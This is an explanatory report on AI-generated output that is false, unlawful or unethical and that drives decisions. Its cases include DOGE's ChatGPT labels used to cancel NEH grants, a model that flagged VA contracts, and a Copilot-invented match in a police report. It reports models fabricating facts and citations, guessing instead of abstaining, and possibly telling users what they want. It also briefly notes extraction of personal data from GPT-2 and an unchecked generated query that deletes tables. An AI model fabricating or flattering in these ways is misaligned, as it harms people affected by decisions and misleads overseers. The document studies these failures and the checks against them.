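# When AI output that is false, unlawful or unethical drives decisions: cases and checks

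## How generated output comes to decide things

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Its best-known form is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At first, people mostly used these models to get drafts and answers that they read themselves. Increasingly, the output goes into a case file, a payment system or another model instead. *Generated output* means anything a generative model produces that something else then uses, whether prose, a label, a number, code, a command or advice. The *downstream system* is the program, person, committee or AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) that receives the output and acts on it. If the downstream system acts on wrong output, somebody can lose a grant, a court case or an income.

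### Why fluent text can be wrong

A language model builds text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every piece that could come next, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it on a huge body of existing text until it predicts that text well. They then fine-tune it to give answers that people find helpful. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains that the resulting system predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Fine-tuning also makes the model tend to agree with the user. This process does not guarantee that a sentence is true or that sending it to someone is legal.

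In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. A *fabrication*, commonly called a hallucination, is a generated statement, source, name or number with no basis in fact or in the input.

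Errors in the training text cause some fabrications, but Kalai and colleagues proved that a model pretrained on a finite body of error-free text will produce them too. Their argument turns writing into a yes-or-no question. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can double as a classifier: count a statement as valid if its probability clears a cutoff, and as an error otherwise. A model that sorts statements badly must also generate bad ones, at a rate with a floor under it:

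error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible wrong ones. The misclassification rate is measured on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that clears the cutoff and the share of the training text that does. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. The misclassification rate is then the main term, and it is high for birthdays missing from the training text, because birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals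 appear often in the training text.

The theorem covers models that have only been pretrained, and a simplified kind of fact. It fits references to books and articles badly, because models are notorious for inventing publications even though other texts usually mention real ones many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor substitute for a database of titles.

Later training removes many of these errors. They argue that it doesn't remove more partly because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains when unsure. They tested a simple remedy on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Judging from their scores, wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, but right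 answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who ranks models by accuracy alone would therefore reject this remedy.

Current models still guess when they don't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis revised in October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the other 9%. When it lacked the answer, it guessed more often than not. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses far less, with wrong answers to only 4% of the questions it failed to get right. A low rate on this measure does not necessarily mean that a model knows much, since the small model LFM3-1.7B comes third at 8%, presumably by declining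 many questions. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 knew more than Fable 5 but also guessed more, and the two effects cancelled out.

### Three kinds of fault

Falsehood gets the most attention, as when a model tells a tenant that the notice period is two weeks when it is four. But an output can also be a *norm violation*, which means it breaks a law, a regulation or an ethical standard, whether or not it is factually true. For example, a model breaches data-protection rules if it drafts a job reference that includes the applicant's medical history, even if all of it is correct. Or a model might advise a charity to write to widows in the week of the funeral because they give more that week. The figures may be right and the law may allow it, but the advice breaks any decent standard of fundraising.

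*Security and Privacy on Generative Data in AIGC* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output the names, addresses and e-mail addresses of real people from its training data. False output can also be unlawful. The survey treats factual accuracy as part of legal compliance, partly because China's interim rules on generative AI require output to be factual.

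False, unlawful and unethical output are worth distinguishing because they call for different checks. An *authoritative record*, such as a case-law database or a contract register, can settle whether a statement is true, but somebody has to apply a rule to decide whether an office may lawfully send that statement to a third party. For ethical faults, there is often no record or agreed rule, so the check depends on somebody's judgement.

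### Four routes to action

A faulty output does little harm if it goes unread, but it starts to matter when a downstream system uses it. This happens in four main ways.

A person may adopt the text, as when a lawyer pastes a paragraph into a filing or an official signs a letter that a model drafted. The person is supposed to check it, but people tend to accept automated advice without looking further, a habit known as automation bias. Experts in the technology do this too. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a study by Ansari of 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Two thirds of the citations were entirely made up, rather than real references with a detail or two wrong.

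Software may act on a field in the model's output. A programmer instructs the model to answer in a fixed format, such as the label "high risk" or a number from 0 to 100, and an ordinary program then uses the answer to sort cases, filter them or make payments. No one has to read the output, and the field usually doesn't allow a qualifier such as "probably".

Software may also run the output as a command, a database query or program code. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a list of security risks in language-model applications, gives the example of a chat feature that writes database queries. If a user asks for a query that deletes every table, and nothing checks the query before it runs, all the tables will be deleted.

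Finally, another model may take the output as its input, and citations in that output can mislead it. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, a 2026 benchmark study, tested seven models, most of them small, and found that attaching a citation to a claim raised their average hallucination rate, whether the citation was real or invented. An invented citation on a true claim raised the rate by 15 percentage points, to 47%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 3 points for DeepSeek V3.2. In part of the test, however, invented citations seemed to make three of the models more careful.

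### One letter, followed through

An invented case shows how these routes combine. A woman applies for a benefit open to people who work no more than 20 hours a week. She encloses a note from her employer: "We cut her hours in March. I think she is on about 18 a week now, though payroll would have the exact figure. It may go back up in the summer."

The benefits office receives far more letters than its staff can read, so a model summarises each one. For this letter it produces "Works 18 hours a week, rising to 24 in summer." The model made up the 24, a plausible number where the employer gave none. Even without that number, the summary would have been somewhat misleading, because it leaves out "I think", "about" and "may", as well as the mention of payroll, the only place where anyone could have settled the matter. Lost caveats like these are fairly common. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on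 Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeatedly put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks. Several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current.

Next, a scoring model receives the summary and the benefit rules, but not the letter. It returns 0.35 as the likelihood that the woman qualifies, with "hours" as the reason. The score reflects some uncertainty, but it omits the uncertainty that matters, which is whether the figures in the summary are correct. The model treated those figures as certain, so it would have returned 0.35 whether they came from a payroll record or an employer's guess.

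A short program then compares 0.35 with a cutoff of 0.5 and marks the claim "refused". Only that word now remains of the employer's hedged paragraph. A template turns it into a notice to the woman that her working hours exceed the limit, and a caseworker signs the notice in a batch of two hundred.

If she appeals, an official opens the file and finds a score, a reason and perhaps the summary. The official needs the *provenance* of the 24, the record of where it came from and what it passed through. That record exists only if somebody designed the system to tie each figure to a passage in the original letter.

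A citation alone would not fill the gap, because the summariser could have cited the employer's letter, a real source, and still invented the 24. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models for this pattern with 950 deliberately hard opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding, each followed by further questions. Outside the coding questions, a claim counted as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, hallucinated about 60% of its claims without web search and about 30% with it, and models often cited a suitable source for details that it did not contain. Error rates also rose in later turns, as the models built on their own earlier mistakes.

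### Scale, speed and harm that stays done

A tired clerk could have misread the same letter, but an automated office can repeat the mistake many more times. If the clerk and the model both get 98 letters in 100 right, a clerk who handles 2,000 letters a year gets 40 wrong, while a model that handles a million gets 20,000 wrong. The model's errors will probably also resemble one another, since the same model processes every vague remark about the summer.

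A good trial run can overstate how reliable a model is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 tasks that people find easy. The top five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and close variants of a task. Most of the remaining failures involved images, so the gap may well be smaller for letters without images.

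Speed makes the errors harder to catch. Refusals can go out within minutes, and by the time an advice centre notices that many of its clients have the same complaint, the office has sent a month's letters with the same error. The office cannot count on the chain to correct itself either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems still struggled in February to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

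Correcting a decision can't always undo the harm. The office can pay the woman her arrears, but it can't give back the flat she lost in the meantime. Kalai and colleagues offer a way to put numbers on this. If the penalty for a wrong answer is L times the reward for a right one, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1+L). That threshold is 50% when L is one, 75% when L is three and 90% when L is nine. They told four leading models of late 2025 these penalties and asked them difficult factual questions. At penalties of three and nine, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything.

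### The fault and the missing check

The refusal in the invented case had two causes. The summariser produced a number with no source, which is a fault in the output. The office let software act on that number without comparing it with payroll, which is a failure to check. The woman would probably have received her benefit if either mistake had been avoided.

OWASP makes a related distinction between improper output handling, where an application passes on a model's output without enough validation, and overreliance, a broader dependence on the output being accurate. It advises programmers to treat the model like any other user and validate whatever it sends to the systems behind the application. This is sound advice against malicious commands and malformed data, but it would not have helped here, because 24 is a well-formed number and an ordinary length for a working week. To stop that number,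 the office needed a *check*, a test that an output must pass before it can drive an action, and the check had to draw on something outside the chain.

The distinction helps determine who should fix what. A model's developer can make fabrications rarer, but only the office can require someone to check with payroll before any refusal goes out.

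## A chatbot's labels and the cancelling of US grants and contracts

In March 2025 two US agencies began using a language model's labels to help decide which grants and contracts to cancel. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) carried out both reviews. President Trump had created DOGE in January 2025 to cut federal spending, and Elon Musk ran it at the time. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, books, archives and museums, a DOGE staff member asked ChatGPT whether grants had anything to do with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, a DOGE engineer used a model to pick out contracts that the department could do without.

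The VA tool made factual errors, many of which fairly ordinary checks would have caught. Many of the NEH labels were also absurd, but a federal court found the grant cancellations unlawful for reasons that didn't depend on whether the labels were right.

### One question, 1,162 times

The NEH normally takes a long time to award a grant. Outside experts review the application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens advises the chair, and the chair decides. Cancellations were very rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could think of only "a couple", and those he remembered involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

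McMahon, the federal judge who heard the grantees' lawsuits, reconstructed the events in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 20 January 2025 the president ordered agencies to end grants connected with DEI, "environmental justice" or "gender ideology", as far as the law allowed. Another order in February gave them 30 days to review their grants and contracts. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium or low for its connection with these subjects, or "N/A" if they saw none.

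On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the NEH's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

He then turned to the grants that NEH staff had rated "N/A". The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the groups suing the government, counted 1,162 of them in a court filing, *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's description with the same question: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and testified that he was unsure what ChatGPT understood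 by it.

The model's only information about each grant was its description. Some descriptions were a paragraph long, but others were much shorter. *NEH Grants* (2026), a spreadsheet of cancelled grants from the court file, describes in one sentence a two-year excavation at Jebel Barkal, an ancient city in Sudan, for which the University of Michigan was to receive $149,782. Fox and Cavanaugh did not look at the applications, the reviewers' comments or the projects' websites either, and Cavanaugh testified that he found the descriptions "thorough".

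Because the question contained the words "at all" and no definition, almost any humanities project could earn a "Yes". ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a plan to digitise recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. It gave the same answer for restoring the oldest Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, because the work would celebrate the culture of the period, and for a new edition of the inscribed laws of ancient Rome, because it would help people understand Roman history and law. For a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, the explanation only restated the project and added "#DEI".

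McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel, and had supplied them. That is possible, since fine-tuning makes models tend to agree with users. But the wording of the question could explain many of these labels by itself. ChatGPT had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a project related "at all" to an undefined idea, which left no good way to indicate that a connection was slight.

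### From a "Yes" to a letter

Fox copied the answers into a spreadsheet with one column headed "Yes/No DEI?" and another headed "DEI Rationale". The second column held either ChatGPT's explanation, word for word, or a note that NEH staff had found DEI involvement. Fox entered "Yes" for every grant the staff had flagged, so the spreadsheet presumably no longer distinguished their "low" ratings from their "high" ones.

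This produced a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants, which combines the staff's flags with ChatGPT's. The American Council of Learned Societies did not split the total, but the number ChatGPT flagged can be roughly estimated. ChatGPT judged 1,162 grants in which the agency's own staff had seen no connection to DEI, and about 400 grants ended up with no flag from either ChatGPT or the staff. If the two lists cover the same grants, ChatGPT answered "Yes" for about 750, or nearly two thirds of those it judged.

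A "No" label from the chatbot gave a grant little protection. Fox and Cavanaugh then reviewed the 400 or so grants with that label, all from President Biden's term, and treated each as wasteful unless it fitted the new administration's priorities. DOGE eventually put about 1,477 grants, worth more than $100 million, on its lists to cancel. It spared about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

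The figure of 97% sometimes given in reports of the case is the share of the NEH's active grants that DOGE cancelled between 1 and 3 April 2025, for whatever reason. It comes from the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and DOGE's lists support it, since 1,477 is 97% of 1,517. It is not the share of grants that ChatGPT labelled as DEI, or a measure of how often those labels were wrong. Nobody could calculate an error rate without first deciding what counts as DEI, which Fox never did.

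Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, noticed that the labels were bad. Congress had given the chair authority over grants. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but on 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a rationale showed no DEI component there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

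Lawyers later questioned McDonald about individual rationales in a deposition, which the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit* dates to 30 January 2026. One rationale concerned a project to digitise old medical books with flaps that readers can lift. ChatGPT had linked it to DEI for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts". McDonald said this mischaracterised the grant. So he could recognise a bad label, but the labels had reached him without any indication of where they came from, and he had no power to act on his doubts.

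The grantees were told even less. Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the NEH's system. They carried McDonald's typed signature, which McDonald had not put there. One version said the agency was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction" and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. The Boston Symphony Orchestra never saw the claim about its concert recordings, so it had little chance to dispute it.

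ChatGPT's full role became known only through the lawsuits. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, with nothing in them about keyword searches or AI. McMahon ordered the government to look again, and it produced about 3,700 more.

By then the cancellations had disrupted people's work. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about the theft of antiquities from a temple in 1962, said her $60,000 grant had required her to take a year's leave from her university. Lee Jasperse lost a whole fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from the NEH.

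### The ruling of 7 May 2026

The Authors Guild, three scholarly associations and a group of individual grantees sued in May 2025. A year later McMahon ruled for them without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the facts that mattered. She held that the cancellations were unlawful on three separate grounds.

DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave the power over grants to the NEH's chair, who must normally hear from the council before approving or rejecting an application. The chair can also act if a grantee later fails to do what the money was for. The government argued that DOGE had only given advice and that McDonald had decided, and McDonald testified that he was "the final decider". McMahon didn't believe this, because McDonald had written the opposite in his email and could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. The president's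 orders did not give DOGE the authority either, because an executive order cannot create a power that Congress has withheld. This ground does not depend on the use of AI and would have applied even if Fox had read every application himself.

McMahon also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing people for their views. The government's lawyers argued that it need not pay for every kind of speech, citing cases such as *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that kept federal family-planning money out of programmes offering abortion. McMahon answered that Congress had set the limit in that case but had set none on DEI at the NEH. NEH grants pay for the grantees' own speech, and the agency has grantees state that their views are not necessarily the agency's. She wrote that a new administration may choose different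 priorities for future grants within the law, but may not take back grants already awarded because it dislikes the ideas it sees in them. She found a related violation for the grants without a DEI label, because DOGE had singled them out for their association with the Biden administration.

The third ground was equal protection, which the Fifth Amendment requires of the federal government. The government needs a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored method to sort people by race, religion or national origin. Its lawyers denied that DOGE had sorted by any of these traits. They said the cancellations served merit, thrift and the priorities of an elected president, and that these aims were enough to justify them.

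The spreadsheets made this hard to maintain. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's explanation rested only on a trait of the people the project was about. It flagged a biography because its subject was "a Black lawyer and jurist". Of two discussion programmes about veterans, ChatGPT said "Yes" to the one on Chinese Americans' experience of war and "No" to the one for veterans and others in West Texas, explaining that the Texan programme "focuses on veterans". Fox gave a similar reason in his testimony. When lawyers asked him why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during the Reconstruction era, should count as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race."

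The government had a stronger argument about which court should hear the case. The Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States to a specialised court, and in two emergency orders in 2025 the Supreme Court had largely sided with the government in similar disputes over grants. McMahon held that this case was different because the plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power, and were not asking her to enforce a contract.

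She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from giving them any effect. But her order does not require immediate payment, so the grantees who had won did not know when they would be paid. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026.

### Whose labels they were

The government also argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. It said Fox had used the model only to bring out the relevant context, and that the model's answers were an "intermediary step".

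The argument would be reasonable if an official used a model to find cases worth a closer look, read each file and then decided for her own reasons. Her decision should then be judged on those reasons. But McMahon found no sign that anyone at DOGE had read the files. Neither Fox nor the government's lawyers could point to a single grant that Fox had kept because he looked at ChatGPT's rationale and disagreed with it. When Fox testified about particular labels, he defended them.

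McMahon called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument" because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. She held that once the government uses AI-generated classifications in an official action, they are its own for constitutional purposes. She compared the government's defence to that of a lawyer who files invented citations and blames the chatbot.

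She didn't settle how much checking would have been enough to make the decisions Fox's own, because she found no meaningful checking. Other laws require human review of some automated decisions.

### The contract tool at Veterans Affairs

The VA's reviewer was Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained his code and the list of contracts it flagged. Lavingia started on 17 March 2025 and had a first version working the next day, using AI to write some of the code. He said nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand within the 30 days the president had allowed. The VA puts the number of contracts at 76,000.

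His program gave a model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. In the first pass, the model extracted basic details such as the contract number and the total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. He used older OpenAI models that the VA already had access to, though other OpenAI models could take in more than 50 times as much text.

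In its first pass, the model wrongly valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. In some cases it had used an irrelevant number from the page, and in others it had been given an outdated version of the contract.

The second pass depended on terms that Lavingia had left vague. He told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but ProPublica found that the prompts did not define "core medical/benefits", "necessary consultant" or DEI. He also told the model to judge whether prices were reasonable, but it had no information about normal prices. It had no list of the services that federal law requires, and it flagged part of the VA's own purchasing system.

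Under these instructions, the model correctly identified one contract as internet service for the VA, and flagged it as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is true in a sense, but a modern hospital can't run without the internet. Another reason in the model's output was that VA staff could probably do the work themselves, which appeared for about a third of the contracts it flagged. The model had no information about the staff, and by Lavingia's own account the VA was under a hiring freeze.

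Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital workers use to move patients safely. The first pass recorded every field as "not found". Without any of that information, the model treated the contract as administrative support in the second pass and labelled it "munchable".

People at DOGE looked at the results and adjusted the prompt so that the tool would flag more contracts. All the clarifications that ProPublica could trace to earlier mistakes dealt with contracts that the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought that a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not "aggressive enough". Apparently nobody added a clarification to stop the tool from flagging things that a hospital needed.

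### Flagged contracts and cancelled ones

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and by June 2025 ProPublica had confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One paid for the upkeep of a gene-sequencing machine used to develop better cancer treatments, another for the analysis of blood samples in a research project, and a third for tools to measure and improve nursing care. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts in all, but did not say how many of those had been on Lavingia's list.

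The tool may not have caused even the two dozen cancellations. DOGE was already choosing VA contracts to cancel before Lavingia arrived, so some of the contracts on his list might have been cancelled anyway. Staff who wanted to keep a service sometimes had only a few hours to respond, and one email limited their responses to 255 characters.

Lavingia admitted that the tool made mistakes and blamed a lack of time and suitable models. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He said that he had passed his list to VA employees, that they later corrected the wrong values, and that the department cancelled nothing without human review. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". He said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and that the VA would not end a service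 to veterans without a plan to replace it.

The numbers partly support these replies. If the VA had simply followed the list, it would have cancelled more than 2,000 contracts rather than nearly 600, so there must have been another step between the label and the decision. At the NEH, by contrast, a DEI label meant cancellation. The quality of the VA's review is harder to judge. Many people inside the department told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decisions, and Democrats in Congress had asked for details of the cancelled contracts but hadn't received them.

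### Format, range and record

Programmers have long had ways to test data before using it, most of which don't need AI. Such tests could catch an error like a $35,000 contract that the model has recorded as worth $34 million.

A *format check* tests whether an output has the form that the next program expects. Required fields must be present, numeric values must be numbers, and labels must come from the permitted list. The number 34,000,000 passes because it is a number. ChatGPT's "Yes." about the Boston Pops also passes, because Fox had asked for an answer in that form. A valid format shows only that software can read the answer. It is no evidence that the answer is true, and it can mislead readers because wrong values look the same as correct ones in a tidy column.

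Format checks are still useful. A rule that stopped any record with missing fields would have caught the ceiling-lift contract after the first pass, and a person could then have opened the document before the model output guesses.

A *range check* tests whether a value is plausible. Applied to one contract at a time, it might not have caught this error, because a department with 170 hospitals may well have real contracts worth $34 million, and a limit low enough to reject the false values would reject those too. The error is much easier to see across the whole batch. Anyone who sorted the spreadsheet by value would have noticed that about 1,100 contracts, totalling more than $37 billion, had exactly the same value.

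The most reliable test is to compare the extracted value with an authoritative record. The US government publishes its contracts in a database called USASpending. A program could use each contract number to look up the official value and set aside any record where the extracted value differed by more than, say, 10%. In this case the two differ by a factor of nearly a thousand. The program could also have taken the value straight from the database, without asking a model for it. Waldo Jaquith, who used to oversee technology contracts at the Treasury Department, told ProPublica that DOGE had looked for the information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

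This comparison can also fail. If the contract number comes from the model too, a misread digit may bring up another supplier's contract, so the program should also match the supplier's name. A contract may mention several amounts, and somebody has to decide which one counts. If VA staff did correct the values, as Lavingia said, they were in effect making this comparison by hand after the model had produced its list.

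None of these checks would have saved the internet contract, because its details could all have been correct and USASpending doesn't record whether a hospital can manage without a service. Giving the model the whole document would have helped in cases like the ceiling lifts, which the contract describes as critical safety devices. It would have done little for the internet contract, because the model already had information about what that contract was for. The error came from the instruction to treat anything other than direct patient care as expendable, and only a better instruction or someone who knew how the hospital worked could have corrected it.

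### When the question is the fault

Having the chatbot read whole documents might have made its labels worse at the NEH. The descriptions already showed that a set of concert recordings had little to do with DEI. A full application is many pages longer and will probably mention students, visitors or a wider public somewhere. If the chatbot is asked whether a project relates "at all" to DEI, any such mention could lead it to answer "Yes".

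If Fox had written a careful definition and found a model that applied it perfectly, the concert recordings, the Dutch house and the Roman laws would not have been labelled DEI. The documentary about the Colfax Massacre might well have kept its label, and DOGE would still have been cancelling its grant because of the film's subject and supposed viewpoint. The government argued that the court would have to check whether each grant really involved DEI. McMahon disagreed. She wrote that many of the labels were plainly wrong, but that their accuracy did not matter because the label marked a grant for cancellation.

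The VA could properly ask which contracts it could do without, and accurate answers would have been useful. But at the NEH, somebody needed to check who was allowed to cancel the grants, and for what reasons, before Fox sent ChatGPT the first description. The law that set up the NEH covers much of this in a few pages. It directs the agency to support work on the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community", yet Fox's list of warning words included "Tribal". McMahon found nothing in the record to suggest that Fox or Cavanaugh had ever read the law.

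## An invented football match in a police recommendation

In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a committee in Birmingham a report on the risks of an upcoming football match between Aston Villa, a local club, and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The police wrote that Maccabi had last played in the UK on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. Maccabi and West Ham have never played each other. A member of the police staff had got the false claim from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that searches the web.

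A football fixture is easier to check than whether a grant relates to DEI, which is open to argument. Nobody checked the fixture before the report reached the committee, which barred Maccabi's fans from attending when the teams met on 6 November. The headline of Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* placed the error "behind" that decision, but the dates suggest the connection was more complicated.

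### From a search to a ban

Craig Guildford (2026), the force's chief constable at the time, described the early steps in a letter to MPs. On 5 September, a week after the fixture became known, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. A football officer also searched Google. The same day, the manager emailed Copilot's results to the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics. The commander noted the invented match in his plan. On 17 September, the manager reported it to the first meeting held under the gold commander, who set the overall strategy.

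The police had a better source than Copilot, a national system where forces share intelligence reports on past matches. Guildford told MPs that an officer had looked there first and found nothing. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed that the system had no entry for Maccabi in Britain. He said the club had played there, but nobody had recorded any incidents. In the transcript, the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), one MP asks whether the lack of an entry was itself the answer. The officers had treated it as missing information, and Copilot then supplied an invented match.

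Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, received the report. Police officers briefed the group orally on 7 October and said they would prefer no away fans. Its chair asked for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander replied by letter on 10 October. On 16 October, after a second oral briefing, the group decided that Maccabi's fans should get no tickets, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day.

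The prime minister called this the wrong decision. Amid the criticism, the chair asked the police to put their case in writing so that the group could give the issue "a wholly fresh consideration". The silver commander wrote the report. The group discussed it on 24 October, apparently the first time its members had come across the West Ham match, and the ban stayed in place.

### Three explanations to Parliament

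On 1 December Lord Mann, the government's independent adviser on antisemitism, read the passage aloud to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, which oversees policing. According to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2025), he told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match. He added that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against Chelsea, and that he had been there.

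Guildford admitted the error and blamed it on "social media scraping". When an MP asked whether the force had done an AI search, Guildford replied, "No, not at all." On 6 January he told the committee, "We do not use AI," and said the match had come from a Google search. His assistant chief constable, Mike O'Hara, also told the MPs that nobody had used AI.

Guildford says he learned on 9 January that Copilot had been used. Three days later he wrote to the MPs to correct his evidence and apologise. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published in February after he had retired, concluded that he had not misled the MPs intentionally. The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and at first nobody had told him about it. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

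The silver commander had received Copilot's results four months before Guildford's second denial. If he had written "Copilot, 5 September" beside the sentence in his report, Guildford could have answered the MPs correctly in December.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, opened a case in January. In August it announced that it was investigating five people (IOPC, 2026). Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, may have committed gross misconduct, and two other senior officers may have committed misconduct. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

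### Eight errors

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had asked the police inspectorate to look into the force's advice. The inspectorate's head replied on 14 January in a letter, Cooke (2026), *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, which listed eight inaccuracies in the written report. One was the invented match, and the other seven concerned disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played the Dutch club Ajax.

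| What the police wrote | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli army | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted some individuals, but not residential communities |
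| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police spoke of one flag; official reports record three incidents |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Other people, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

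All seven errors about Amsterdam make the disorder look worse than it was, and most of them put more blame on Maccabi's fans. If the police had simply been careless, some of the errors would probably have gone the other way. Cooke concluded that *confirmation bias* had influenced the force's advice. The inspectorate defines this as a tendency to interpret new information as confirming existing beliefs, as Jacques (2026) reported in *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*.

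Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part, and he attributed the force's one-sided public statements to carelessness. Mahmood was harsher. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) quotes her saying that the force "sought only the evidence to support their desired position".

### How much the match mattered

The invented match probably contributed almost nothing to the original ban. Cooke reviewed recordings of both oral briefings and found the first largely accurate and the second free of the errors in the later report. The group therefore seems not to have heard of the match when it made its decision on 16 October. The IOPC describes the written report as having "underpinned the decision", but the report dates from 24 October, so it can only have supported keeping the ban.

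The commanders had known about the match since September, so it could still have affected what they recommended. But they were then planning to admit Maccabi's fans. They changed their minds after 1 October, when a chief inspector held a video call with Dutch commanders about the Amsterdam disorder. Roberts called the information from that call the "tipping point".

The passage Mann read out also doesn't mention any trouble at the match. If Maccabi's fans had visited London two years earlier without incident, that would have been a reason to let them come to Birmingham.

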